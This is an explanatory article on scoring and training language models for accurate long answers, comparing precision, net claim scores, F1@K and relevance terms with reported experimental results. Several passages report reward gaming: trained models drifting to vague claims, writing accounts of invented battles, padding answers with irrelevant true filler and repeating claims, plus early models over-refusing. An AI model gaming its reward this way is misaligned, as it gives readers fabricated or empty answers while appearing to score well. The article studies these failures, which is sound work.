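# Designing utility functions for long-form generation: balancing helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness

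## What a score for a long answer has to weigh

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write answers that run to many paragraphs and contain dozens of factual statements. Late in training, developers have the model answer many questions, score each answer, and use an algorithm to adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A rule that gives every possible answer a number, higher for better, is a utility function, and developers who train on it usually call the number the reward. Designing a utility function for long answers is hard because the same text should contain what the question calls for, be accurate, and not put anyone in danger. These goals conflict, and the model can also decline to answer, which avoids every error but doesn't help the reader.

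### Training a model against a score

After its first and longest stage of training, a language model only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave the name and the dates of his presidency and then stopped.

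Much of that further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes in three steps. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions. They then collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better, and train a separate reward model to predict those judgements. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to favour answers like those that scored well. In RLHF, the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing answers.

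The difference between two answers' reward-model scores predicts how often people will prefer the higher-scoring one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses a formula under which a one-point lead means a person will prefer that answer about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead about 88%. A program can also supply the reward in place of a model of human preferences, by checking the result of a mathematics problem or counting true and false statements in factual writing, while the rest of the procedure stays much the same.

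Most trainers also subtract a penalty equal to a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those it had before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, consider the penalty important because a reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and because without the penalty the model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring answers. Bai and colleagues thought it might be unnecessary. They set β at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty typically subtracted less than a tenth of a point.

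Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Trainers supply pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as better. The algorithm raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, taking larger steps on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. Because the formula measures both probabilities against those of the starting model, it includes the KL restraint without a separate term, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

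*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write a group of answers to one question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers earn 2, 3, 5 and 6 points, the average is 4 and the differences are −2, −1, +1 and +2. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) divides these differences by their standard deviation. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

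DPO and GRPO both compare answers to the same question, so the absolute level of a score has no effect. Adding ten points to every answer to a hard question, for example, would not change how either method trains the model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions lead to the same best policy if they differ only by an amount fixed for each question. DPO uses only which of two answers scores higher, while GRPO also uses the size of the gaps. A designer therefore has to get the order and spacing of scores right among the possible answers to one question, including "I don't know".

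### How long answers differ from exam questions

Exam-style tasks suit this method because a program can compare a calculation's result with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper largely from Meta, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain that long factual answers are unsuitable because no consistent and precise method exists for verifying them, and a language model acting as judge is unreliable, since it is itself prone to inventing facts.

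A request for a biography of a minor figure has no single correct answer to compare a response with, so scorers check its atomic claims instead. An atomic claim is one self-contained factual statement, extracted from a longer text and checked on its own. For example, a biography of Maria Claes, an imaginary Belgian botanist, might include the sentence "Claes, born in Ghent in 1871, taught at the city's school of horticulture." This yields three claims: that she was born in Ghent, that she was born in 1871, and that she taught at the school. In *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios and colleagues, 2025), the extraction step replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense without its neighbours. A larger model with access to Wikipedia then judges each claim true or false. Other systems search the web for evidence. The work is slow. Chen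 and colleagues report that one such tool, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer before they rebuilt it for speed, and they cite an estimate of four dollars per answer for human checking.

The checked claims give two simple measures. Precision, which some papers call accuracy, is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. Detail level is the number of supported claims. Neither quite measures coverage, the share of what the question calls for that the answer contains. Computing coverage would require a list of everything relevant about Maria Claes, and Chen and colleagues see no reliable way to compile such lists for open-ended questions. Detail level is often used as a proxy for coverage, but twelve true remarks about Belgian botany in general raise it as much as twelve about Claes.

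The model also chooses how much to say, and the choice affects accuracy. A biography, unlike the answer to an exam question, can be two sentences or two pages long. Chen and colleagues observe that producing a single correct fact is much easier than producing fifty without an error, yet both answers have perfect precision. On six sets of fact-seeking questions, they found that QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave more supported claims per answer than its conventional counterpart Qwen 2.5 32B (27.3 against 21.9) but had lower precision (38.3% against 51.4%). Either model could be preferable, depending on what one wants from an answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, however, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures, with lower precision (44.7% against 55.0%) and fewer supported claims (27.0 against 30.7).

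A long answer also makes the training signal less precise. The model receives one score for the whole text, so the standard form of these methods reinforces or discourages every sentence equally. If an answer with twelve true claims and eight false ones scores above its group's average, training makes the false claims more likely along with the true ones. The model can learn to distinguish true claims from false ones only through comparison across many answers.

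### Three aims and two meanings of "harmless"

Much of the vocabulary for these aims comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, as concisely as it can. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of doubt, so that claims it makes with 80% confidence turn out true 80% of the time. A harmless one avoids offence and discrimination, and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. Askell and colleagues expected these criteria to conflict and thought the best behaviour would be a compromise between them.

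In this scheme, false statements fall under honesty. Bai and colleagues kept the same sense of harmlessness a few months later, inviting crowdworkers to provoke the model into helping with harmful goals, such as a bank robbery, or into using toxic language. The resulting comparisons formed a dataset separate from the one on helpfulness, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) also describes. Honesty had no dataset of its own, but workers on the helpfulness task were told to pick the "more helpful and honest" answer, so accuracy entered the training as a part of helpfulness, to the extent that workers could detect errors.

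Piché and colleagues use the words differently, calling a model helpful if it produces as many true claims as possible and harmless if it limits the number of false ones. They cite Bai and colleagues for pairing accuracy with harmlessness, although the harmlessness data in that earlier work concerned dangerous and offensive text. Their usage has some justification, since a false biography can injure both its subject and a reader who relies on it. But limiting false claims is different from avoiding dangerous text, and a scoring rule that achieves one may not help with the other. Working instructions for a bomb may contain only true claims, and a wrong birth year for Maria Claes endangers nobody. It is clearer to use "harm from error" for the damage that false statements do to people who rely on them, and "harmful content" for text that is dangerous even if true.

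A score for a long answer has to weigh completeness, accuracy (which limits harm from error) and the absence of harmful content. Here, "abstain" means to decline a question for lack of knowledge, and "refuse" means to decline because the content would be dangerous. Many papers, including the one by Piché and colleagues, use "refusal" for both.

Declining to answer scores well on everything except completeness, since "I don't know" contains no false claim. Bai and colleagues suspected that a reply like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score, and some of their early models recommended therapy to users who voiced any displeasure. Reward models trained on human preferences can also err in the opposite direction, by favoring a well-written falsehood over an honest admission of ignorance. In one test, Bai and colleagues gave their reward models two replies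 to a question about American presidential elections. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other was fluent and claimed to have done the search, but got the number of electors wrong. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply. This was the worst case in the test, and people had written both replies, so it may be weak evidence about typical model output.

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, a proposal for research at OpenAI, Hilton (2022) wanted assistants that rarely commit "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. He suggested a provisional target that 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use should be free of such falsehoods. A model can meet this target by saying very little, but Hilton added that the assistant must also remain competitive with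 other systems and must not hedge unreasonably. He left open how to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness, writing that the criteria others had suggested were "not yet precise enough to be turned into training objectives".

### Four replies to one request

Suppose a model is asked for a biography of Maria Claes and writes four replies. Answer A makes 4 true claims and no false ones, answer B makes 9 true and 3 false, and answer C makes 12 true and 8 false. The fourth reply is "I don't know".

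| Reply | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| C | 12 | 8 | 60% |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Completeness and accuracy rank these replies differently, even with no harmful content involved. Ranked by the number of true claims, the order is C, B, A, "I don't know". Ranking by precision reverses the first three to A, B, C and leaves "I don't know" unranked, because it makes no claims and its precision is therefore zero divided by zero.

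A designer can simply assign a precision to "I don't know", but each obvious choice has a drawback. If it counts as 100% precise, it ties with A and beats B and C, and a model trained on this score can maximize it by abstaining on every question. If it counts as 0%, it scores below a reply with one true claim and ninety-nine false ones, so the model should always guess. Piché and colleagues point out that average accuracy also gives one true claim the same score as many true claims, so it cannot properly compare answers of different lengths, let alone an answer with an abstention.

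The same difficulty appears in measurements of real models. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the same paper, asked variants of Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, for short biographies of people from Wikipedia, many of them very obscure. The original model almost never abstained and averaged 13.5 claims per request, of which 45% were true. Two retrained variants both reached 91% accuracy. One abstained on half of the requests and averaged 7.3 claims, while the other abstained on 85% and averaged 1.8. These averages evidently count a declined request as zero claims, so the biographies the two variants did write were about equally long. Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two variants, though the first answers more than three times as often. Piché and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report several measures together.

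Evaluators can do that, but GRPO needs a single number for each reply, and DPO needs at least a judgment of which of two replies is better. That judgment is easy for some pairs. Any rule that rewards true claims should rank A above "I don't know", since A adds four true claims and no false ones. In the other comparisons, the additional true claims come with false ones. Moving from A to B adds five true claims and three false ones, and moving from B to C adds three true claims and five false ones. Whether either move improves the biography depends on how many true claims it takes to make up for one false claim.

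## Scoring an answer by its true and false claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a widely used measure of accuracy in long answers, calculates each answer's precision, which is the share of its claims that a trusted source such as Wikipedia supports. It does not specify how many true claims make up for a false one. Precision ranks the biographies of Maria Claes in the order A, B, C. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the questions it answers, so "I don't know" gets no score.

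### Average accuracy as a reward

Min and colleagues built FActScore to evaluate models. Human checkers scored model-written biographies of 183 people at 42.5% for OpenAI's InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. Min and colleagues warn that a model can raise its score by abstaining more often or writing fewer facts, so they recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. In their own results, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca's biographies contained 17 facts on average and Vicuna's 46. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) reports both the share of correct facts and their number.

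Ignoring the number of facts does more damage when a trainer uses the share of true claims as a reward. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to one claim about Claes and 90% to each of nineteen others. If it writes all twenty, about eighteen will be true and its expected accuracy is 90.25%. If it writes only the most probable one, its expected accuracy is 95%. The one-sentence answer earns the higher expected reward, and adding any of the other claims would lower it.

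In practice, rewarding a higher share of true claims may do little to shorten answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled several answers to each question, used Wikipedia to pick the more accurate answer in every pair, and trained on the pairs with DPO. They dropped ties, so a perfect one-claim answer paired with a perfect twenty-claim answer would have taught the model nothing about length. The biographies still did not shrink. A version of Llama 2 7B that already wrote biographies averaged 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect facts before this training, and 17.1 correct and 2.0 incorrect facts after it. When the model's own confidence was used instead of Wikipedia, errors fell about as much, but correct facts also fell slightly, to 11.3.

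The set-up probably helped, because Tian and colleagues used well-known people, about whom the model had plenty to say, and all the sampled answers were short paragraphs. None of the candidates was an abstention, so the trainers never had to decide how to score one. Researchers still score answers in much the same way. *Mask-DPO* (2025), for example, uses the share of sentences without errors. But a score that must also handle obscure people, answers of different lengths and "I don't know" has to take into account the number of claims as well as the share that are true.

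### A price for each false claim

Piché and colleagues give an answer one point for every true claim and take away λ points for every false one. Abstaining scores zero. With T true claims and F false ones, the score is

score = T − λF

The error penalty λ is hard to choose directly, so Piché and colleagues derive it from a target accuracy, ρ*. This is the accuracy at which an answer is worth exactly as much as abstaining. An answer with N claims, of which a share ρ* is true, has ρ*N true claims and (1 − ρ*)N false ones. Setting its score to zero gives

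ρ*N − λ(1 − ρ*)N = 0

N cancels, leaving λ = ρ*/(1 − ρ*), or equivalently ρ* = λ/(1 + λ). The penalty is 1 for a target of 50%, 4 for 80%, 9 for 90%, and 99 for 99%, where one false claim offsets 99 true ones.

The four replies about Maria Claes now all have a score:

| Reply | True claims | False claims | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
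| C | 12 | 8 | 4 | −20 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1, B is the best reply, and A and C tie. At λ = 4, A is best, and B and C are worse than saying nothing.

Moving from A to B adds five true claims and three false ones, so by the same formula it raises the score if 5 is greater than 3λ. That requires a λ below 5/3, which corresponds to a target accuracy below 62.5%, the accuracy of the eight added claims. Moving from B to C adds three true claims and five false ones, so it raises the score only if the target is below 37.5%. An answer can exceed the target accuracy overall and still score lower than a shorter answer. With a target of 70%, B is 75% accurate and scores 2, but A scores 4, because the claims that B adds are only 62.5% accurate.

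The score can also be written in terms of the answer's accuracy, ρ, and its length:

score = (1 + λ) × N × (ρ − ρ*)

Length raises an answer's score if its accuracy is above the target and lowers the score if its accuracy is below it, whereas average accuracy does not depend on length. This is why C, with twenty claims at 60% accuracy, falls so far when the target is 80%.

### When to make a single claim

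While writing, a model can at best estimate the probability that each of its claims is true. A claim with probability p of being true adds p − λ(1 − p) to the expected score. This is positive when p is above λ/(1 + λ), which is again ρ*. At λ = 4, the model should state Claes's birth year if it estimates a more than 80% chance that the year is correct, and otherwise leave it out.

The rule is much older than language models. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule for a pattern recognition system, for example a machine that reads handwritten digits and can set aside the ones it finds unclear. If a misreading costs 1 and setting a digit aside costs c, the machine should commit to a reading only when its probability is above 1 − c, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. *Abstaining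 Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a version in which a correct answer has a cost too. The system should abstain when its probability of error is above

(cost of abstaining − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)

A correct claim earns 1 point, an error loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. The model should therefore make a claim when its chance of being wrong is below 1/(1 + λ), or equivalently, when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ).

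Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* considers impossible in practice. For a single decision, the system only needs to know whether the probability is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Ranking whole answers requires more precise estimates, because an answer's expected score adds up the probabilities of all its claims, and estimating 96% instead of 88% changes the total.

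Writing a long answer means making this decision for each claim. The best answer under this score contains every claim whose probability is above ρ* and no others. If no claim passes, the best answer contains no claims and scores zero, the same as abstaining, so a designer doesn't need a separate rule for when to decline the whole question.

Piché and colleagues state the threshold for the whole answer, saying that the model should abstain if the answer's expected accuracy is below ρ*. This rule is correct if the model can only give one finished answer or abstain. As a test of quality it is too lenient, because an answer with doubtful claims can pass if its other claims raise the average enough. For example, an answer with ten claims that are each 90% likely to be true and ten that are each 20% likely has an expected accuracy of 55%, so it passes at ρ* = 50%. Its expected score is 11 true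 claims minus 9 false ones, or 2. Without the ten doubtful claims, the expected score would be 9 minus 1, or 8. The net claim score ranks the shorter answer higher, but that only helps if someone has written it.

### How ReSearch writes and ranks answers

Piché and colleagues built a search algorithm, ReSearch, to produce such answers. It uses no outside reference. The model drafts biographies, estimates which of its own claims are probably true, and writes new drafts around those claims. In their main experiments, with a target accuracy of 50%, each question went through these steps:

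1. The model writes 16 biographies of the person, each up to four sentences long.
2. It splits every draft into atomic claims. One sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins, for example, becomes six claims, among them that he was a test pilot and that he is American.
3. It estimates the probability of each claim. To do this, it reads a random selection of sentences from its own drafts and gives a number from 0 to 100 for how probable the claim is in light of them. It repeats this with other selections and averages the results. The idea is that facts the model knows will recur across drafts, while invented details will vary.
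4. It puts the claims with a probability above ρ* into a new prompt, which asks for a biography that includes these facts but may add others, and writes 16 new drafts. Three rounds of drafting give 48 drafts in all.
5. The algorithm adds a reply that declines to answer, with a score of zero, and ranks it together with the drafts by expected score.

In one example, an early draft about the engineer Vannevar Bush wrongly said that he worked on the Harvard Mark I, which was Howard Aiken's computer. It also mentioned Bush's 1945 essay "As We May Think". Its expected score was 4.73. The next round's prompt listed safer facts, such as that Bush was an engineer and an American. The new draft left out the Mark I, but also the essay, which is one of the things Bush is best known for. Its expected score was 9.48.

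Piché and colleagues then compared three ways of training the model on the ranked drafts. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the best draft. For DPO, they made four pairs from the two best and two worst drafts. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) resembles GRPO but compares each draft's score with the average score of the others. After training, the model answers in one attempt, with no search.

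This approach depends on the probabilities from the third step, which were rough. For Llama 2 7B on biographies, the average calibration error was 0.30, meaning that the stated probabilities differed from the actual frequency of true claims by about 30 percentage points on average. The method Tian and colleagues had used, which asks the model the same question many times and takes the frequency of the most common answer as the probability, had an error of 0.43 in the same test.

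### Results on biographies and historical events

Piché and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, to write short biographies and accounts of historical events. They took more than 8,000 subjects for each task from Wikipedia. In the final evaluation, they used Llama 2 70B to check the claims. The table shows results for biographies, where a declined request counts as zero claims.

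| Model | Accuracy | Claims per request | Abstention | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original | 45% | 13.50 | 1% | −1.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to abstain if unsure | 48% | 11.89 | 11% | −0.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, average-accuracy search and RLOO | 91% | 1.81 | 85% | 1.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, ReSearch and RLOO | 91% | 7.34 | 50% | 6.24 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 31% | 13.25 | 1% | −5.13 |
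| Mistral 7B, ReSearch and RLOO | 84% | 3.28 | 71% | 2.52 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, told to abstain if unsure | 60% | 13.12 | 1% | 2.86 |

Two Llama models are both 91% accurate, but one has about four times the net claim score of the other. The scoring rule used in training doesn't account for all of this gap. Piché and colleagues explain that the comparison search not only ranked drafts by average accuracy but also wrote its 48 drafts in a single round, without rewriting them around the likely claims. RLOO shows the largest gap of the three training methods. With DPO, the model trained on ReSearch data wrote 6.14 claims, compared with 4.57 for the model trained on the comparison search's data. With SFT, it wrote fewer claims (3.87 compared with 4.76) and scored higher only because its accuracy was 90% instead of 74%. Piché and colleagues also compared the two scoring rules directly and report an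 advantage for the net claim score.

At λ = 1 the score is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, so the table also gives the number of each. The original Llama model averaged about 6.2 true and 7.3 false claims per request. After ReSearch and RLOO it averaged about 6.8 true and 0.6 false, so readers got no fewer true claims on average even though the model declined half of the requests.

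Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model without this training, scored slightly higher than the trained Mistral 7B. Mixtral wrote about 8.0 true and 5.1 false claims per request, while the trained Mistral wrote about 2.9 and 0.4. Mixtral's lead depends on the low penalty for false claims. At λ = 4, the same counts would give Mixtral about −12.5 points and the trained Mistral about 1.4.

Historical events were harder. The original Llama model got 36% of its claims right and scored −4.02, while the best trained version, which used DPO, got 62% right and scored 3.46. With the same method, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 66% and its score from −5.23 to 1.70. Learning to abstain did not seem to harm other skills, though Piché and colleagues checked this only once. A Mistral model trained on ReSearch data solved 30.2% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 29.3% for the original.

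As expected, Mistral declined more biographies and made fewer but more accurate claims in the rest as the target accuracy rose. With a target of 10%, it declined 1% of biographies and averaged 17.6 claims in each of the others, of which 45% were true. With a target of 50%, it declined 35% and averaged 9.2 claims, of which 78% were true. At 80%, it declined 78% and averaged 5.0 claims, of which 89% were true. Llama 2 followed the same pattern up to a target of 70%. Raising the target to 80% increased the share of biographies it declined from 60% to 78%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 87% to 85%. Piché and colleagues found that the model's probability estimates were poor in this range, so a stricter threshold removed answers without selecting the claims more likely to be true.

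### Why abstaining raises a FActScore

Piché and colleagues also ran the Llama models on the original FActScore test, which covers 183 people. Llama 2 7B had scored 36.8% and 46.7% with two earlier methods for reducing false claims. The model trained with DPO on ReSearch data scored 87.6%, and the one trained with SFT 93.0%. They attribute part of this lead to the measure, which excludes questions that a model declines.

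Suppose a model writes ten claims about each of a hundred people. Nine of the ten are true for each of the fifty most famous people, and seven for each of the other fifty, so its FActScore is 80%. If the model declines to write about the less famous fifty, its FActScore rises to 90%. But at λ = 1, each missing biography would have added 4 points, from seven true claims minus three false ones, so the net claim score falls from 600 to 400.

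The trained models differ in a similar way. In the main biography experiment, the SFT model declined 73% of requests and had a net claim score of 3.12, while the DPO model declined 52% and scored 4.65. Yet the SFT model had the higher FActScore. The model trained with DPO on average accuracy also reached a FActScore of 85.8%, so a high FActScore is weak evidence for one reward over the other.

### Vaguer claims and invented battles

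The trained models were more accurate partly because their claims became less specific. A vague claim is more likely to be true than a precise one, and both earn one point if true. When asked about the country singer Vince Gill, the original Llama model gave a birth year, named songs and said how many awards he had won, with some errors. After training with ReSearch and DPO, it described him as "a legend in the genre" with a "soulful voice". A Mistral version wrote, "He is a singer and has a successful career."

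Llama 2 70B rated the biographies' level of detail at about 6 for the original Llama model, about 5 for the model trained with RLOO on average accuracy, and less than 3 for the one trained with RLOO on ReSearch data. The model with the best score in the table therefore wrote the least detailed biographies of the Llama models compared. Its 7.34 claims per request are not directly comparable with the other RLOO model's 1.81, and the fourfold difference overstates how much more a reader would learn. A separate count of named entities, such as people, places and dates, showed a broadly similar loss of detail.

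A more serious problem was that some models wrote about events that never happened. Piché and colleagues made up 30 people and 30 historical events, on which a model should always abstain. All three Llama models trained on ReSearch data declined to write about any of the invented people. The SFT model also declined all of the invented events, but the RLOO model declined only 33% and the DPO model only 20%. The DPO model thus wrote accounts of 24 invented events, and it also scored highest of the Llama models on real events. Every Mistral model trained on ReSearch data declined all of the invented events.

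Piché and colleagues suspect that the two Llama models had over-optimised the reward, which favours less detailed claims when the model is unsure. Claims such as "The battle was a significant turning point in the war" fit almost any battle. If they are often true of real battles, a model can raise its score by writing them about any name that sounds like a battle. The training data contained no invented events, so training did not penalise this habit.

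### What the count takes for granted

*OpenFActScore* (2025) restates several assumptions that the score inherits from FActScore: that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that facts in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well. Other subjects may not, and even in biographies, training can push a model towards claims that violate them. For example, whether Vince Gill is a legend is a matter of opinion, but the checker has to mark the claim true or false.

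The checker can also be wrong about plain facts. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that human checkers had marked as unsupported and found that the checkers had made three mistakes. One involved the claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia mentions on the newspaper's page but not on his. ReSearch has a different weakness during training because it relies on agreement among the model's own drafts. If all 48 drafts contain the same false claim about Claes, the claim looks well supported.

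Adding up claims also counts each one as a separate piece of information, so repeating a claim can raise the score. The Llama model trained with ReSearch and RLOO mentioned Gill's "soulful voice and versatile guitar playing" twice in one short biography, and the second mention earns points again unless the claim splitter removes duplicates. Errors can also come in groups. Min and colleagues found that later claims in an answer are less accurate than earlier ones, partly because one mistake leads to others. This grouping doesn't change the expected score, since expected values add up whether or not the errors are connected. At λ = 1, a biography with ten claims that each have a 60% chance of being true has an expected score of 2. So does a ten-claim biography that has a 60% chance of being entirely right and a 40% chance of describing a different Maria Claes, though a reader might well prefer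 the first.

Weighting all claims equally is the assumption furthest from what readers want. It gives "Michael Collins is retired" as much credit as the claim that he piloted the command module of Apollo 11, and penalizes a wrong birth year as much as a false report of a criminal conviction. Answer A could earn its four points by stating that Claes was a woman, a Belgian, a botanist and a teacher. Min and colleagues give a similar example from a real model, a biography of Mary I of England. Almost all its claims are correct, but it describes how Mary was excluded from the succession without explaining how she was restored to it and became queen. The net claim score doesn't penalize this omission because it counts only the claims an answer contains.

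## Paying for completeness

Checking the claims in an answer doesn't show what the answer leaves out, such as how Mary I became queen in an answer about her life. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, would ideally measure coverage against all correct, relevant facts, but nobody has a complete list of those for an open question. Designers therefore reward something they can count, such as true claims or the checklist points an answer covers.

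### A quota of true claims

The simplest substitute is to choose a number K of true claims and treat any answer that reaches it as complete. An answer with T true claims then has a recall of T/K, up to a maximum of 1. F1@K combines this recall with precision by taking their harmonic mean, which is low if either of the two is low:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no true claims scores zero. With K = 10, answer B about Maria Claes has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 0.82. The table shows how the ranking changes with K.

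| Reply | True claims | False claims | F1@4 | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| C | 12 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the three biographies ranks first under one of these quotas, so the choice of K largely determines how much accuracy to give up for detail. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took the measure from an earlier scorer called SAFE and set K to the median number of claims that the compared models made in each subject area. K needs to vary in some such way because answers differ greatly in how many checkable claims they contain. Song and colleagues counted 2.31 per sentence when GPT-4 continued passages from non-fiction books, and 0.03 when it wrote stories. But the median depends on which models are compared, and adding a few wordy ones makes every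 concise answer look less complete. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead, which gives a lower quota for the same answers.

Chen and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and prefer to report the number of supported claims directly. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five training methods on a common benchmark and found that changing K affected the scores more than any of the methods did.

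F1@K can also reward a model for adding claims that are probably false. For an answer with N claims that has not yet reached the quota, the formula simplifies to 2T/(N + K). Adding a claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's probability of being true is more than half the current score. The score cannot exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 50%. B scores 0.82 at K = 10, so adding a claim with a 42% chance of being true would raise its expected score. Once an answer has reached its quota, only precision affects the score, and a new claim helps only if it is more reliable than the average claim already there.

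High quotas make the first problem worse. FactAlign, a method Amatya and colleagues tested, uses F1@100 to select which answers to reinforce. An answer with 30 true claims out of 40 scores only 0.43, and adding a claim with a 22% chance of being true would raise its expected score. F1@K also gives abstention a score of zero, which is lower than any answer with a true claim.

### A bonus for detail and a check on relevance

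Chen and colleagues use a reward with no quota. With d as the weight on detail and r as the weight on relevance, it is

reward = T/(N + 1) + d × ln(1 + T) + r × win

The first term is nearly the precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second grows with the number of true claims, but each one adds less than the last. Going from 5 to 11 adds as much as going from 11 to 23. The last term adds r if a judge prefers the answer to one written by the model before training. Answers in the wrong format receive −1.

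With d = 0.1 and no relevance term, A scores 0.96, B scores 0.92, C scores 0.83 and "I don't know" scores 0. B overtakes A when d is above about 0.16, and C overtakes B when d is above about 0.46. Abstaining scores worse than any answer with a true claim, as it does under F1@K.

The added 1 in the denominator also rewards length. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at a fixed precision, an answer earns more from the first term when it makes more claims. A perfect answer scores 0.50 with one claim, 0.80 with four and 0.95 with twenty. This removes the incentive to write a single safe sentence, but it has little effect on long answers, since going from twenty claims to forty raises a perfect answer's score by only about 0.02.

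Neither of the first two terms depends on the question. Chen and colleagues saw the consequence in an early experiment, when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long series of correct statements about immigration law instead. These filler claims, which are true but do not help answer the question, raised both precision and detail.

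Chen and colleagues then tested the parts of the reward separately. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on about 4,000 invented fact-seeking questions, using a version of GRPO with four answers per question. A larger Llama model extracted the claims from the answers and checked them against web search results. The table gives averages over six sets of test questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

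| Reward | d | r | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
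| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Training on precision alone made the answers more accurate and added 6.5 true claims on average, yet the judge preferred the original model more often than not. Adding the detail bonus improved both factual measures again but cut the share of wins to 36.9%, the lowest in the table. A designer who tracked only precision and the number of true claims would have chosen this model. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

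Replacing the detail bonus with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept most of the gain in precision. Chen and colleagues present this version as their main model, although its detail weight is zero. They consider a detail weight of 0.01 reasonable for people who want longer answers.

The last row shows that a large detail bonus can outweigh the relevance check. Losing the comparison lowers the score by 0.1. With d = 0.1, a model can offset this by increasing its true claims from 9 to about 27 at the same precision, which is easy to do with filler. With d = 0.01, it would have to multiply the number of true claims by about 22,000.

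Controlling length did not solve the relevance problem either. Chen and colleagues used DPO to train a model on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within about 10% of each other in length. The model's precision rose to 67.8% and its true claims to 25.7, but it won only 37.8% of comparisons.

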